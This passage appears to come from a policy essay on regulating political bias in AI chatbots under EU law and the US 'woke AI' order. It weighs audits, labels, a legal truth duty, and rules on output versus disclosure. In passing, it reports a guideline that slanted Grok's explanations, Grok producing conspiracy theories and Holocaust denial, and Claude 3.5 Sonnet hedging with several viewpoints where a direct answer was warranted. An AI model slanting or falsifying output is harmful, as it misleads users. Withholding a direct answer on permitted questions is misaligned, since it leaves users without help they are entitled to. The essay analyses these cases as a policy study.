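Extending the DSA's audits and data access to chatbots other than ChatGPT would address a weakness of pre-release tests, which cannot catch later changes to a chatbot's instructions. A company can make such changes overnight, and a single guideline was enough to slant Grok's explanations of posts on X.

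Audits are expensive for small companies, and researchers who study real conversations need strong privacy safeguards. A more serious objection is that an authority with the power to order design changes, such as making a chatbot less favourable to a political party, is deciding what the chatbot should say. Kuenzler and Schmid themselves warn about government pressure on AI companies, so this part of their proposal needs tighter limits than they give it. An auditor could be allowed to publish any political lean it measures, with no authority able to order the company to correct it.

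### Labels for all AI-generated text

Legislators could extend Article 50 to require a visible label on every published text written or altered by AI, with no exception for private users or edited articles. This would avoid the need to define bias. In Case B, the neighbours would at least learn that AI had written or altered the posts.

The strongest reply comes from experiments in which telling people that a text came from an AI barely changed how much it persuaded them. A universal label would also appear on so many texts, including those in which an AI only corrected a comma, that readers would probably stop noticing it. Fisher and colleagues describe a more informative label that would mark biased answers as biased, but they point out that no established classifier exists for political bias.

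### A duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a new legal duty for providers to address "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. One such answer does little damage, but millions of them could gradually degrade shared knowledge and make it more uniform, according to *Do large language models have a duty to tell the truth?*, the University of Bristol's announcement of a talk on the proposal.

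Wachter and colleagues examined EU human rights law, the AI Act, the DSA and liability rules, and found only limited duties to tell the truth, which apply to particular sectors. They propose a new duty that would cover both general-purpose and specialised models. They base it on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a German case in which Google was liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

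Its best argument is that companies currently have more reason to limit their liability than to make their models truthful. In a University of Oxford (2024) statement, Wachter says the aim is to move development towards "public governance of truth". That phrase will alarm people who worry about the state deciding what is true, although courts already decide whether statements are false in defamation and consumer cases.

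For communication bias, the main problem is that a slanted answer, such as the wealth-tax summary, may contain no false statement. Wachter and colleagues include biased information in their definition, so they clearly want the duty to cover more than false statements. But the more it covers, the less it can rely on facts that a court can check.

### The case against regulating lean

Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to express opinions and to receive and share information without interference by public authorities. Users of a language model have this right, though the model itself does not, and companies can invoke it too. A newspaper can legally support a party, so a company could argue that it should be allowed to offer a conservative or socialist chatbot.

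The Charter allows restrictions on this right that are lawful, necessary and proportionate, and Article 11 also requires respect for the pluralism of the media. Supporters of regulation could argue that a few dominant chatbots with the same hidden lean threaten that pluralism. This is a reasonable argument for helping people find other views, but a weaker one for banning lawful answers.

Another objection concerns who would decide what counts as balanced. Kuenzler and Schmid note that governments have used public safety and public health to justify restrictions on speech, and that the Commission, a political body, enforces much of EU digital law. A government could describe criticism of itself as bias, and even well-intentioned officials would tend to treat their own position as the centre.

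Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that full political neutrality is impossible. A moderate view is still a political view, and staying silent can favour whichever side is stronger. Neutrality is hard to judge by an answer's consequences, which nobody can fully predict, or by the developer's intentions, which outsiders cannot see. Models also learn from human text and ratings, and their answers vary by chance.

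They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do it. The table shows each one applied to a question about a wealth tax.

| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | It explains what a wealth tax is, without assessing it | The answer may be useless or contain a hidden slant |
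| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable positions | Somebody must decide which positions are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | The slant can still influence the user |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives every user a similar answer | All the answers may have the same slant |
| Reflective neutrality | It adopts each user's own politics | Users hear only what they already believe |
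| System transparency | The company publishes the chatbot's known leanings | Publishing them does not remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Chatbots with different leanings compete | Users need to know the leanings and may find the contradictions confusing |

Several of these versions of neutrality conflict. For example, a chatbot cannot both give everyone the same answer and adopt each user's politics. If a law required only "neutral" output, companies would have to guess which version applied, or officials would have to choose one.

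Balance is not always desirable either. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several viewpoints 69% of the time, although they thought these questions needed a direct answer. A neutrality rule could encourage more such responses. Perfect neutrality is impossible, but Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality is a matter of degree, so some chatbots can be less biased than others. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot is moving closer to a stated standard.

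### The US order on "woke AI"

The United States has tried to require neutrality, but only in AI that the government buys. President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the order's example of an ideological bias or social agenda, "diversity, equity, and inclusion". The order therefore treats one side's politics as the bias to be prevented.

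The Office of Management and Budget's instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), are more modest and mainly require information. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired prompts. An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation.

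The neutrality principle prohibits developers from "intentionally" building partisan judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. So it would not clearly cover the accidental lean in Case A.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance to its own buyers in May. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) welcomed the aim but criticised the execution because sellers evaluate their own models, the instructions do not require independent tests, and agencies need to change existing contracts only where "practicable". Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in warning that Grok violated the order, citing conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial in its output. By March the administration had taken no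 action and was expanding its use of Grok.

This episode supports the warning about officials defining neutrality, because the government chose a politically loaded example of bias and then kept buying a model that critics had good grounds to call biased. But the episode is also evidence that a government can turn a vague demand for neutrality into fairly concrete questions about tests and instructions.

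### Rules on output and rules on disclosure

An output rule limits what a model may say, for example by requiring equal space for both sides of a tax debate. A disclosure rule requires the provider to measure and publish the slant of the model's answers without restricting them. The main objections apply differently to the two kinds of rule.

| Objection | Rule on output | Rule on disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
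| It restricts free expression | Strong, because it limits lawful answers | Weaker, because the company may keep its lean |
| Officials would define neutrality | Strong | Partly applies, because somebody must choose the tests |
| Neutrality is impossible | Strong | Weak, because a test can report the distance from a stated baseline |
| Companies would train for the test | Applies | Applies |
| Knowing about a bias does not stop its influence | Does not apply | Strong |

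Disclosure still interferes with a company's freedom by forcing it to publish something it might prefer to keep quiet. But this is easier to justify than dictating answers, particularly if the published results are factual. In Case A, the company could report how often its chatbot recommends each party and how often that party best matches the voter's answers. In Case B, the platform could report how far its button moves posts for and against a proposal. Neither figure requires an official to decide which opinion is right.

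A regulator would find it hard to keep politics out of its choice of tests. If it measured only bias against the government, its results would be accurate but one-sided. Using several tests from independent researchers and publishing the prompts and answers would reduce this danger, because critics could rescore the answers by their own standards.

A disclosure rule can also become a rule on output if penalties depend on the score. The US instructions come close to doing this, because an agency can use the information it collects to demand corrections and end a contract. If the EU fined companies for publishing a high bias score, they would have a reason to make their chatbots refuse political questions. Fines for withholding or falsifying results would not create that incentive, but they would leave a company free to report a large bias and do nothing about it.
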